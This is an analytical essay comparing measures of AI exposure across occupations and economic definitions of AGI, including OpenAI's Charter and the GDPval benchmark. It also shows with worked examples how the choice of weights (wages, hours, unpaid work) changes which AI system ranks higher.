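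Anthropic's observed exposure measure, published in March 2026, captures more of that work. It gives credit only to tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as possible for a language model and that people use Claude for often enough at work. Such a task gets full credit if Claude does it automatically and half credit if Claude only helps a person. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. If Claude does half of a clerk's work automatically, helps with another fifth and is hardly ever used for the rest, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 60%.

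Computer programmers had the highest exposure score, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers, scored zero. On average, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with zero exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

This compares only the two ends of a scale, so it can't show that exposure rises steadily with pay. Customer service and data entry are among the most exposed jobs but aren't especially well paid, and the most exposed quarter can have high average pay while including many such workers. The data also come from one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming, which pays well. A task that people usually do with a competitor's model could count as unexposed.

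Anthropic found no clear difference in unemployment trends since late 2022 between the jobs most exposed to automation and jobs with no exposure. It did find tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations.

### Schaal's index of Moravec's paradox

All these measures depend on the machines of their time, so they can go out of date quickly. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by scoring how easy tasks should be to automate in principle. The theory comes from Erdil, who expects machines to take longest to master evolutionarily old skills that nearly everyone has to about the same degree.

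Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors. The models scored each task 0, 1 or 2 on each factor, with 2 meaning easiest to automate. The examples come from his instructions to the models.

| Factor | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance (PV) | Equally trained people differ widely, as in designing trading strategies | They perform about equally, as in drawing blood |
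| Data abundance (DA) | Many digital examples exist, as for fixing software | Hardly any exist, as for adjusting machinery by feel |
| Tacit knowledge (TK) | A beginner can do the task, as with data entry | It takes years of experience, as with inspecting a venue for an event |
| Algorithmic gap (AG) | The brain has little advantage, as in writing software manuals | The brain has a large advantage, as in plumbing |

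An occupation's exposure *E* is the weighted average of its tasks' scores:

*E* = Σ *w* × ¼(PV + DA + TK + AG) ÷ Σ *w*

The weight *w* is 2 for tasks that O*NET classifies as core to the job and 1 for the others. A job with one core task scored 2, 2, 0 and 2 (average 1.5) and one other task scored 0, 0, 2 and 0 (average 0.5) has an exposure of (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 1.17 out of 2.

The five highest-scoring occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The five lowest were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings and oilfield labourers. The high score for pharmacy technicians is probably a mistake, because one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave much higher scores than the others to jobs with "technician" in the title. It also successfully rated only about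 60% of tasks. The other two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81.

Among broad categories, management, technical and scientific jobs scored highest for exposure, while maintenance, farming and construction scored lowest. Exposure generally rose with pay. Schaal describes his results as consistent with Moravec's paradox and notes that they match Erdil's predictions about science, software, art and management.

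The scoring instructions made these results almost inevitable. Schaal told the models to give a 0 for algorithmic gap to any task that needs significant physical manipulation, such as plumbing, and to treat low variance between workers as a sign of evolutionary refinement that should lower the score. Construction involves many physical tasks, so it was bound to score low. Anyone who doubts that physical work is hard for machines would reject these instructions and have no reason to accept the resulting scores. The index is useful for working out what the paradox implies for each job, but it can't also be evidence that the paradox is true.

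The correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings may be weak outside support, even though the two sets of instructions were completely different. Eloundou and colleagues asked what a language model could speed up, and a program that produces text can't do much for a rock splitter, so both sets of scores are bound to separate desk jobs from physical ones. That division alone could produce a high correlation, even if the two sets disagreed about the order of jobs within each group. Comparing them on desk jobs only would be more informative.

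The best test would compare the scores with what machines later learned to do. Taxi driving would be a difficult case for the index. Drivers must combine sight with spatial awareness and react to the physical world. Schaal's instructions describe these abilities as strengths of the human brain, yet driverless taxis are already in service.

### Does tacit knowledge rise with pay?

Schaal appears to contradict himself about tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. In his abstract he says it has a positive relationship with wages, but he later calls it the only factor with a negative one.

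The conflict comes from the scoring. A score of 2 always means easy to automate, so a task that requires a lot of tacit knowledge gets a 0 and one that requires little gets a 2. Well-paid jobs tend to require more tacit knowledge and therefore score lower on this factor. This weakens the overall link between exposure and pay, so the link must come from the other three factors.

Schaal's definition of tacit knowledge makes this result less interesting than it sounds. He instructs the models to consider whether beginners can do the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. Senior and highly trained people usually earn more, so this definition almost guarantees a link with pay. It also differs from Autor's, in which breaking an egg is a perfect example of knowledge that people can't put into words. Under Schaal's definition, breaking an egg would presumably need little tacit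 knowledge, because a beginner can do it. Much of what makes cleaning and care hard for robots would therefore raise a job's exposure on this factor when it should lower it.

### Whether AI will narrow the pay gap

Schaal concludes that AI might make pay more equal if it replaces workers mainly in well-paid jobs and income from owning capital stays the same. Acemoglu and Loebbing predict that AI will make pay less equal. In their simulation, AI takes over many new tasks without making machines much more productive at the tasks they already do. The least skilled workers lose more than they would from an equivalent general fall in the cost of machines, and the most skilled gain because demand for their work rises.

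The disagreement is mainly about whether people keep an advantage in the most complex work. Acemoglu and Loebbing assume that people do, and fitted their model to changes in American pay between 1980 and 2016–17, when no machine could write software from a description. Their model also allows for the case where machines take over everything above a certain level of complexity. AI's recent results in mathematics and programming make that case worth taking seriously, though its failures at open-ended research suggest that people still have an advantage in some complex work. Exposure scores can't settle this because they don't show where displaced workers will look for jobs or how many people will then compete for the remaining work.

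### Robots and the missing common scale

Anthropic's study of robots found that the workers most exposed to them earn less than average, as Webb had found using patents. This is the opposite of the pattern for language models, but the findings are compatible because each measure covers only one kind of machine. For example, a home care aide scores close to zero for exposure to language models, while a programmer would score close to zero for exposure to robots.

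The link between pay and exposure to language models is limited evidence about Moravec's paradox, because it mostly reflects that language models do desk work, which tends to pay better than physical work. To show that better-paid work is easier for machines in general, researchers would have to measure desk tasks and physical tasks on the same scale, for example by how reliably the best available machine does each one and at what cost. Schaal's index puts them on one scale, but it takes the difference between them largely from the theory.

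The table gives the direction that each group of researchers found or, for Acemoglu and Loebbing, derived from a model.

| Study | Technology | Jobs most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Autor, with Levy and Murnane | Computers that follow written rules | Middle-paid |
| Acemoglu and Loebbing | Automation in general | Middle-paid at first, then low-paid as machines get cheaper |
| Frey and Osborne | Machine learning and mobile robots | Low-paid |
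| Webb | Robots | Low-paid |
| Webb | Software | Middle-paid |
| Webb | AI, from patents before modern language models | High-paid |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Language models, expected time savings | High-paid |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Language models, use of Copilot | Only slightly better-paid |
| Anthropic | Language models, use of Claude | Better-paid than jobs with no exposure |
| Schaal | AI in principle | High-paid, partly by design |
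| Anthropic's robot study | Robots | Low-paid |

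## OpenAI's Charter and GDPval: general AI defined by paid work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the researchers behind the robot Shakey, proposed testing for human-level AI by counting the jobs a machine can do. This puts desk work and physical work on the same scale. Several later definitions of AGI kept his idea of measuring AI by paid work but left out physical jobs.

### Nilsson's employment test

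In Alan Turing's test, a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. Nilsson wanted to replace it with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the key passage. Nilsson's 22 sample job titles included programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also housekeeping cleaner, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer and hand packer.

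He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He answered that people do all of those jobs, so human-level AI should be able to do them too. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) calls the employment test even more demanding than asking a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

The fraction has two weaknesses. First, a thousand single-purpose machines could pass the test together even if none of them were general, and Nilsson himself argued for building systems that could learn new jobs as people do. Second, it counts job titles and ignores how many people hold them. Each title on his sample list counts for about 4.5%, so geographers count as much as home health aides, although the United States has fewer than 2,000 geographers and more than four million aides.

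### What the Charter leaves open

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. When the promise applies therefore depends on what counts as "most" of the work.

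"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or dollars, and the choice can matter a lot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys of experts whose median forecast for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The experts didn't expect an even chance of the full automation of labour until 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

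The Charter doesn't specify whether physical work is included. Anthropic estimates that 54% of US working hours are spent on non-physical work. If "most" means more than half the hours, a system that did all of this work better than people would do most of the work even if it couldn't pick up a cup. Its share would probably be higher in dollars, since desk work tends to pay better. If "most" means 90%, the system would also need to do more than three-quarters of the physical work.

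The Charter also doesn't specify whether a machine has to be cheaper than a person to "outperform" one. In Anthropic's robot study, adding that condition cuts robots' share of US work from about 34% to 0.3%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions AGI twice in a newer statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), but doesn't define it.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed a more exact definition for a 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance. He measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" do a task if companies could set it up to do the task within a year and would profit from doing so. If AI could readily do tasks that accounted for $20 of every $100 of cognitive work in 2020, it would score 20%, even if prices changed later. Keeping the weights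 fixed matters because automation changes what tasks are worth.

| Definition | What it counts | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs | Included | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "Most" work, unit not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Davidson, 2023 | Economic value in 2020 | Left out | AI must be profitable to use |
| METR | "The vast majority" of work, unit not stated | Left out | Not stated |

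METR's definition also requires expert-level work, including complex projects that last for months. METR lists some purely financial definitions too, such as an AI system that generates $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to measure, but it is poor evidence of generality because a company could earn that much from a product that does a few things for many people.

### How OpenAI chose the work in GDPval

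In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of paid work named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the occupations:

1. They kept the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Together these make up about three-quarters of GDP.
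2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the largest share of its workers, and calculated its wage bill.
3. They had the language model GPT-4o label each of the occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and kept the occupation if at least 60% of its work was digital.
4. In each sector they took the five remaining occupations with the largest wage bills. Retail has only four, which makes 44 in all, with combined pay of about $3 trillion a year.

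The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) describes the GDPval occupations as the highest-paying jobs in their sectors, but a large wage bill can also come from having many workers. Customer service representatives qualify because their wages total $124 billion a year, although their individual pay is modest.

The first step excludes most cleaning and repair work. It removes dishwashers and hotel cleaners because hotels and restaurants contribute less than 5% of GDP, and it removes plumbers along with the rest of construction. Pay affects this step too, since a sector's contribution to GDP consists largely of wages and profits. If hotels doubled their cleaners' pay and raised room prices to match, the sector's share would rise, although the rooms would be no harder to clean.

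Care aides come closer to inclusion, because health care is one of the nine sectors. Their total earnings are more than $100 billion a year, higher than those of three of the five health occupations that OpenAI chose, so only the digital filter can have excluded them. OpenAI explains in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that it wanted to start with occupations where AI could have the most effect on productivity. That aim is sensible for a maker of language models, but it favors work that those models do well.

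The filter also lets in some jobs with a lot of physical work. OpenAI weighted each task by the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, all scaled to a maximum of 1. Suppose a job has one physical task with a weight of 1 and two paperwork tasks with weights of 0.8 each. Its digital share is 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or 62%, so it passes, even if the physical task takes up most of the day. A similar effect may explain why registered nurses, with a wage bill of $323 billion, count as mainly digital. GDPval's nursing tasks include work such as writing a care plan, but not physical care such as turning a patient over.

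OpenAI used total wages to choose GDPval's occupations but not to weight their scores. Every occupation has 30 tasks, five of which are in the public "gold" set used for scoring. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but each occupation counts for 1/44 of the result. Different weights could change which model comes first.

For the conference version of *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) changed "tasks" to "knowledge-work tasks" in the summary but kept "Real-World Economically Valuable Tasks" in the title.

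### How experts wrote and graded the tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They based the tasks on work they had done and estimated how long each would take, and other professionals in the field checked the estimates. Each task consists of a request, usually with files to work from, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Half of the 1,320 tasks take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours. OpenAI priced each task by multiplying its hours by the occupation's median hourly wage, which gives a median price of $147.

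At this stage, Patwardhan and colleagues also left out desk work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or requires people to talk to each other, use a company's own software or handle personal data. The gold set covers 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations.

To grade the work, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a small difference between two models may not mean much. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

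### From 47.6% to a chess-style rating

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

Such a score depends heavily on the standard used. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% in the first results. When other experts reviewed the work that had lost, they judged about 29% of it bad or dangerously wrong, and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If acceptable work had been enough, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 39% + 61% × 71%, or 82%, with the same output.

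OpenAI also announced that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That comparison leaves out checking, which cost $86 per task on average, compared with $361 for an expert to do the whole task. Suppose an expert tries GPT-5 once on each task, checks the result and redoes the 61% that aren't good enough. The average cost is $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $306, a saving of 15%. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the same method costs about $402, so the expert would do better to work alone. These estimates don't include the cost of disastrous mistakes that the expert misses.

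The testing company Artificial Analysis uses GDPval's tasks to rate models against each other, much as chess players are rated from their games. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led the company's list with a rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. The ratings show which model does better work but not how often it matches a professional, so they can't be compared with the earlier percentages. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GDPval among its additional tests and no longer in the company's main index.

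Better GDPval scores are only loosely linked to how much people use a model. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar found that, across 19 kinds of business department, use of the most advanced models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation. With only 19 departments, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 15% of the time even if there were no link.

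### Why other tests of desk work give different results

A month after GDPval, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as animations, architectural plans and small video games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects.

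| Test | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, September 2025 | Tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations | GPT-5: 39% |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | Whole freelance projects | GPT-5: 1.7% |
| GDPx, November 2026 | Work in 11 fields, including chip design and law | Best model: 12% |
| Epoch AI's test, November 2026 | The research group's own office work | Best models: 65% on average |

The gap between GPT-5's two results probably comes from differences in the projects rather than a stricter standard, since both tests compared its work with a professional's. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, while GDPval's tasks took about nine, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Freelance projects also often ended in a video or a three-dimensional model, and a language model can write a competent report about a building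 long before it can produce usable drawings of one.

The amount of guidance also affects the results. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. An employee often has to work out what the manager wants before starting, and GDPval's full instructions remove most of that difficulty. Epoch's test is closer to an ordinary job in that the group knew from experience what it needed from the work. But the models it tested were a year newer than those in the first Remote Labor Index results, so the difference between 65% and 2.5% partly reflects progress in AI.

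In *GDPx*, written for the technology newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject choosing work by its share of GDP. They argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few fields where the best models earn back their high price. Their benchmark therefore includes chip design and financial trading but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at the start of November. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) updated the results and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

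This is a reasonable way to follow the most advanced models, but Kan and colleagues use "economically valuable" to mean what customers would pay an advanced AI to do, whereas Nilsson started with what people are paid to do. A system could master all 11 fields without being able to do most jobs.

None of these tests uses a random sample of paid work. Their designers could have raised or lowered every score by choosing easier or harder projects, so a result of 12% or 65% isn't an estimate of the share of desk work that AI can do. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same test or tracking progress over time.

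### Ten mental abilities with equal weights

Researchers can define AGI by mental abilities instead of wages. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of studies of human ability tests. The score has ten equally weighted parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

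GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Because the abilities were weighted equally, its mathematics score couldn't make up for its inability to learn from last week's work. That weakness would make an employee very hard to work with, but it would hardly affect scores on a test of self-contained office tasks.

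Equal weights are still a choice, since nothing in the theory makes hearing exactly as important as reasoning. Memory makes up 30% of the score because it is divided into three parts. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to prioritise breadth, and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of a machine's motors and sensors. Evidence from robots counts against this exclusion. When a remote operator used the home robot Neo to do chores, the operator relied on the same motors and sensors that Neo would use alone, so the hardware was good enough for the work. Neo lacked the ability to control that hardware, which is at least partly a mental skill. The definition could reasonably exclude a robot's weak grip, but leaving out all control of movement also excludes much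 of what Moravec thought would be hardest for machines.

GDPval leaves out cleaning and lifting because the work isn't digital, and the ability score leaves them out because the work isn't purely mental. An AI system could therefore score perfectly on both without being able to clear a table.

### Comparing the families of definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones compared five families of AGI definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. He rated one example of each on five criteria: whether it gives a clear test, requires breadth, defines how autonomous the system must be, specifies what to compare the system with, and keeps the same meaning over time.

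| Family | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
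| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The Charter gets only partial marks for breadth because whoever applies it can choose the occupations, as OpenAI did for GDPval. On stability, Aguilera Briones notes that the labour market changes slowly, but that there is no rule for reinterpreting the definition as occupations change. Davidson's base year would help with that. Aguilera Briones also considers who controls a definition, and finds that OpenAI wrote the Charter's and can revise it internally. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and says that others still need to test the method, so the table is best read as one person's careful opinion.

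His best argument for the economic definitions is that they measure something people care about. AGI would matter largely because of its effect on work, and a definition based on work addresses that directly. A government can't tell from an AI's high score on mental abilities whether millions of people are about to lose their jobs.

His main objection is that economic value is not a mental ability. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without thinking like a person, and a system can match people at something nobody pays for. If a machine had to be cheaper than people to count as doing the work, Britain's car-wash machines would have lost much of their score when cheap hand washing spread. That drop would be useful for forecasting employment, but the machines would not have become less capable.

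## How the choice of weights changes which system ranks higher

Any single score for how much work a machine can do is an average over different kinds of work, and somebody has to decide how much each kind counts. To calculate the score, multiply each task's weight *w* by the share *m* of the task that the machine can do, add up the results, and divide by the total weight:

score = Σ (*w* × *m*) ÷ Σ *w*

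If the weights are wage bills, this is the wage-weighted score. If they are hours, it is the share of working time the machine could take over.

Suppose an economy has 100 hours of paid work a week. System A is a language model that can do 90% of the desk work and nothing else. System B drives vehicles and controls robots, and can do 90% of everything except desk work.

| Work | Hours | Hourly pay | Wage bill | A can do | B can do |
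|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 30 | $60 | $1,800 | 90% | 0% |
| Driving and packing | 30 | $22 | $660 | 0% | 90% |
| Cleaning and care | 40 | $16 | $640 | 0% | 90% |

System A can do work that accounts for $1,620 of the $3,100 total pay, or 52%, and system B can do $1,170, or 38%. A can do 27% of the work measured by hours, and B can do 63%. If "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter means more than half, only A meets that threshold by pay and only B meets it by hours.

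Each system does 90% of its own kind of work, so A ranks higher whenever desk work has more than half of the total weight. Desk work has 58% of the weight by pay and 30% by hours, so A ranks higher when work is weighted by pay and lower when it is weighted by hours.

### When all weights agree

The choice of weights doesn't change the ranking when one system does at least as much of every task as another, and more of at least one. That system scores higher with any set of positive weights, because the gap between the two scores is a weighted average of the gaps on each task, and none of those gaps favours the other system. For example, a newer model that did 95% of the desk work and 10% of the driving and packing would score higher than A whether tasks were weighted by pay, hours or any other positive measure.

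Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that if each of two items beats the other on some component of a weighted average, some weights rank the first item higher and others rank the second higher. Their example was the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averages health, education and living standards. Putting nearly all the weight on one component where a country does better ranks that country higher.

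Weights therefore matter only when systems have different strengths, and language models often have similar ones. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested ten models on 143 kinds of work activity, using real questions people had asked chatbots. The models ranked in a similar order from one activity to the next. One model was clearly ahead in 37 activities, and in 35 of those it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The choice of weights would therefore make little difference when choosing among these ten models. But they are all chatbots, and the test covered only their written answers. Weights would matter more in a comparison between a chatbot and a driverless car, because their strengths differ.

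Foster and his co-authors also measured how far the weights can move before a ranking reverses. Weighted by pay, A leads B by 14.5 percentage points. B leads by 90 points in cleaning, so A's overall lead disappears once 14.5 ÷ (14.5 + 90), or about 14%, of the weight has moved there. Erasing B's lead by hours takes a larger shift, with 29% of the weight moving to desk work. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a minimum and a maximum for each, and Seth and McGillivray test whether a ranking holds throughout such a range. In the invented economy, agreeing that desk work deserves between 30% and 58% of the weight wouldn't determine which system ranks higher, because the order changes at 50%.

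A reversal of this kind appears in the results of *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which counted the freelance projects each AI agent completed to a professional standard and added up what professionals had charged for them. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more in total ($1,180 against $858). The percentages amount to about five projects and four, so a single lucky success could have changed either order. Both models completed less than 1% of the work by dollar value, because the projects they completed were much cheaper than the average of $633.

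### Work that nobody pays for

So far the invented economy includes only paid work. People also clean their own homes and look after their own children and parents, which has a weight of zero in a wage bill. Suppose they do 40 hours of this work a week, B can do 90% of it, and an hour is worth $16, the price of hiring somebody. The total value of work rises to $3,740. A now scores 43% and B 47%, so B ranks first even when the weights are dollars.

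The result depends on the price assigned to an hour of housework, and A would still rank higher if that price were below $12.50. Some economists value housework by what people give up to do it, which is usually their own hourly wage. If that averaged $31, as in the paid part of this economy, A would score 37% and B 53%. Weighting by hours requires no price, because an hour of washing up at home counts the same as an hour of paid work.

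Leaving out unpaid work also makes the score depend on who does the cleaning. If households did ten of the 40 paid hours of cleaning and care themselves, the wage bill would fall by $160 and A's score would rise from 52% to 55%, even though the model and the amount of cleaning needed would be the same.

A forecast of lost wages should leave out unpaid work, because that work earns no wages. A claim that a machine can do most of what people do is harder to defend if it leaves out unpaid work, because much of that work consists of handling varied objects in untidy rooms, where robots are still unreliable.

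### Counting pay twice

Researchers can also accidentally count wages twice. GDPval's price for each task already includes the occupation's wage, so if they then weight occupations by their wage bills, they multiply by the wage again. In the invented economy, the weights would become hours times the square of the wage. A's score would rise from 52% to 73%, and B's would fall from 38% to 17%.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (October 2026) took care to avoid this in *Joules-to-GDP*, which measures how much valuable work AI models do per unit of energy on 220 GDPval tasks. They price each task as GDPval does and count its value if the model's work is as good as the expert's. To combine the occupations, they weight each sector by its share of GDP and divide that weight among the sector's occupations by number of workers. If a sector has 10% of the weight and its two occupations employ 300,000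 and 100,000 people, the occupations get 7.5% and 2.5%, regardless of their wages.

This removes differences in pay within a sector, but some double counting probably remains between sectors, because a sector's contribution to GDP includes the wages it pays. Using employment for both steps would remove the rest, but the weights would then no longer reflect each sector's output.

The same paper reports both time saved and dollar value, and the two measures can rank the task categories differently. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 saved an average of 2.6 hours per software task and 2.9 hours per personal-service task, such as planning a trip for a hotel guest. Its net value was $186 per software task and $54 per personal-service task. With only five software tasks and ten personal-service tasks, the difference in hours could easily be chance, but most of the difference in dollars comes from wages.

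### When automation makes work cheap

Suppose companies use A so widely that pay for desk work falls from $60 to $6 an hour. If the hours stay the same, the wage bill for desk work drops to $180 and the total to $1,480. A can still do the same work as before, but its score falls from 52% to 11%, while B's rises from 38% to 79%.

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024) objects to definitions like the Charter's. Once a technology outperforms people at some valuable work, he argues, that work will "cease to be so economically valuable" and people will move to something else, as they did when machines and animals took over most farm work. Few people a thousand years ago could have imagined a management consultant. A language model sent back to that time would be of little use, he adds, because it can't milk cows or bring in the harvest. He concludes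 that AGI is a useless and even misleading concept.

Freezing the weights at the pay and hours of one base year, as Tom Davidson's definition does, answers the first part of this objection. If the base year comes before the fall in pay, A keeps its 52%. Mazeika and colleagues use a similar method to measure how much AI lowers the cost of freelance work. They keep the same bundle of projects and the professionals' original prices, then calculate how much less the bundle would cost if clients used AI for every project it can do more cheaply. If AI cut the cost of one $200 project in a $1,300 bundle to $10, the saving would be about 15%, and later changes in freelancers' fees wouldn't affect it.

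Current weights are a poor way to rank capabilities, because a system can lose points by being useful. The size of the loss also depends on how much more work customers buy when the price falls. If they bought ten times as much desk work at $6, the wage bill for desk work would still be $1,800 and A would still score 52%.

ParrotRobot (2025) nevertheless argued for current weights in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, but it would be odd to say that farm machines now do most economically valuable work. On this view, AI should count as AGI only if it could still do more than half of the valuable work after the economy had adjusted. A reader called robo replied that if someone in 1800 asked how much farm machinery would matter, its tiny share of the 2025 economy would lead them to conclude, wrongly, that it wouldn't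 matter much.

ParrotRobot answered that, with frozen weights, AGI could arrive without anyone noticing. If companies automated half of today's tasks over 50 years with ordinary software, the score would pass 50%, but people would see only slow economic growth. This is a fair criticism of using a frozen score to define AGI, but it is a weaker criticism of using one to compare two systems in the same year, because both are scored on the same list of tasks.

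The second part of Togelius's objection is harder to answer, because a list from 2020 can't include jobs that people invent later. Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial reply. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. That is plausible for desk work, but it is still a prediction. Researchers could check it by testing a system only on kinds of work that appeared after its training ended.

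The example of the model among the cows shows that economic value depends on time and place. A definition can account for that by specifying a base year and country. The argument is no reason to reject definitions based on mental abilities, so Togelius's conclusion about AGI in general goes further than his case against the economic definition.

### Would pay come to match machine difficulty?

If machines could do everything, pay might depend on what the machines cost. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works this out in a model where people and computers can both do any task. The amount of a task that gets done is

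*X* = *L* + *Q* ÷ *α*

Here *L* is hours of human work, *Q* is the computing power used on the task, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one hour of human work. If *α* is 50, then 100 units of computing power do as much as two hours of human work. A task that no computer can do has an infinite *α*. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every task, and he assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

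In the long run, an hour of human work is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose a unit of computing power costs $2, and replacing an hour of human work takes one unit for bookkeeping and 15 for plumbing. Bookkeepers who can do nothing else then earn $2 an hour and plumbers earn $30. Restrepo shows that workers' total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI, provided that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. But wages stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

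Pay would then seem to track machine difficulty, at least when difficulty is measured by cost. The model has two exceptions. The first is that pay depends on the hardest task a worker can do, and people who could do both jobs would all choose plumbing. If everybody could do every task, everybody would earn the same, and we couldn't tell from wages which tasks were hard. This matters for cleaning and care because so many people can do them.

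The other exception is what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which the economy can keep growing without. Examples are arts and crafts and, in his view, possibly hospitality. Companies may never automate some of this work, because so many people are available to do it that they earn less than the computing cost of replacing them. A hotel cleaner could remain hard to replace and badly paid, for the same reason that employers now choose low-paid workers over dishwashing robots.

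Another problem is that pay settles at these levels only after computers can do every task. A system that could do every task would score 100% with any weights, so wages would become a better guide to difficulty only once they were no longer useful for ranking systems. Before that point in Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks computers can't yet do often get large temporary pay rises, and their pay falls suddenly when computers can do those tasks.

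In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pay to fall soonest for work whose results a computer can measure, however prestigious or complex. They expect pay to stay high where results are hard to measure or somebody has to accept liability for them. Their prediction fits AI's early progress in mathematics and programming. But a fee for accepting liability reflects how costly a mistake would be, so under this account too, pay would only partly follow machine difficulty.

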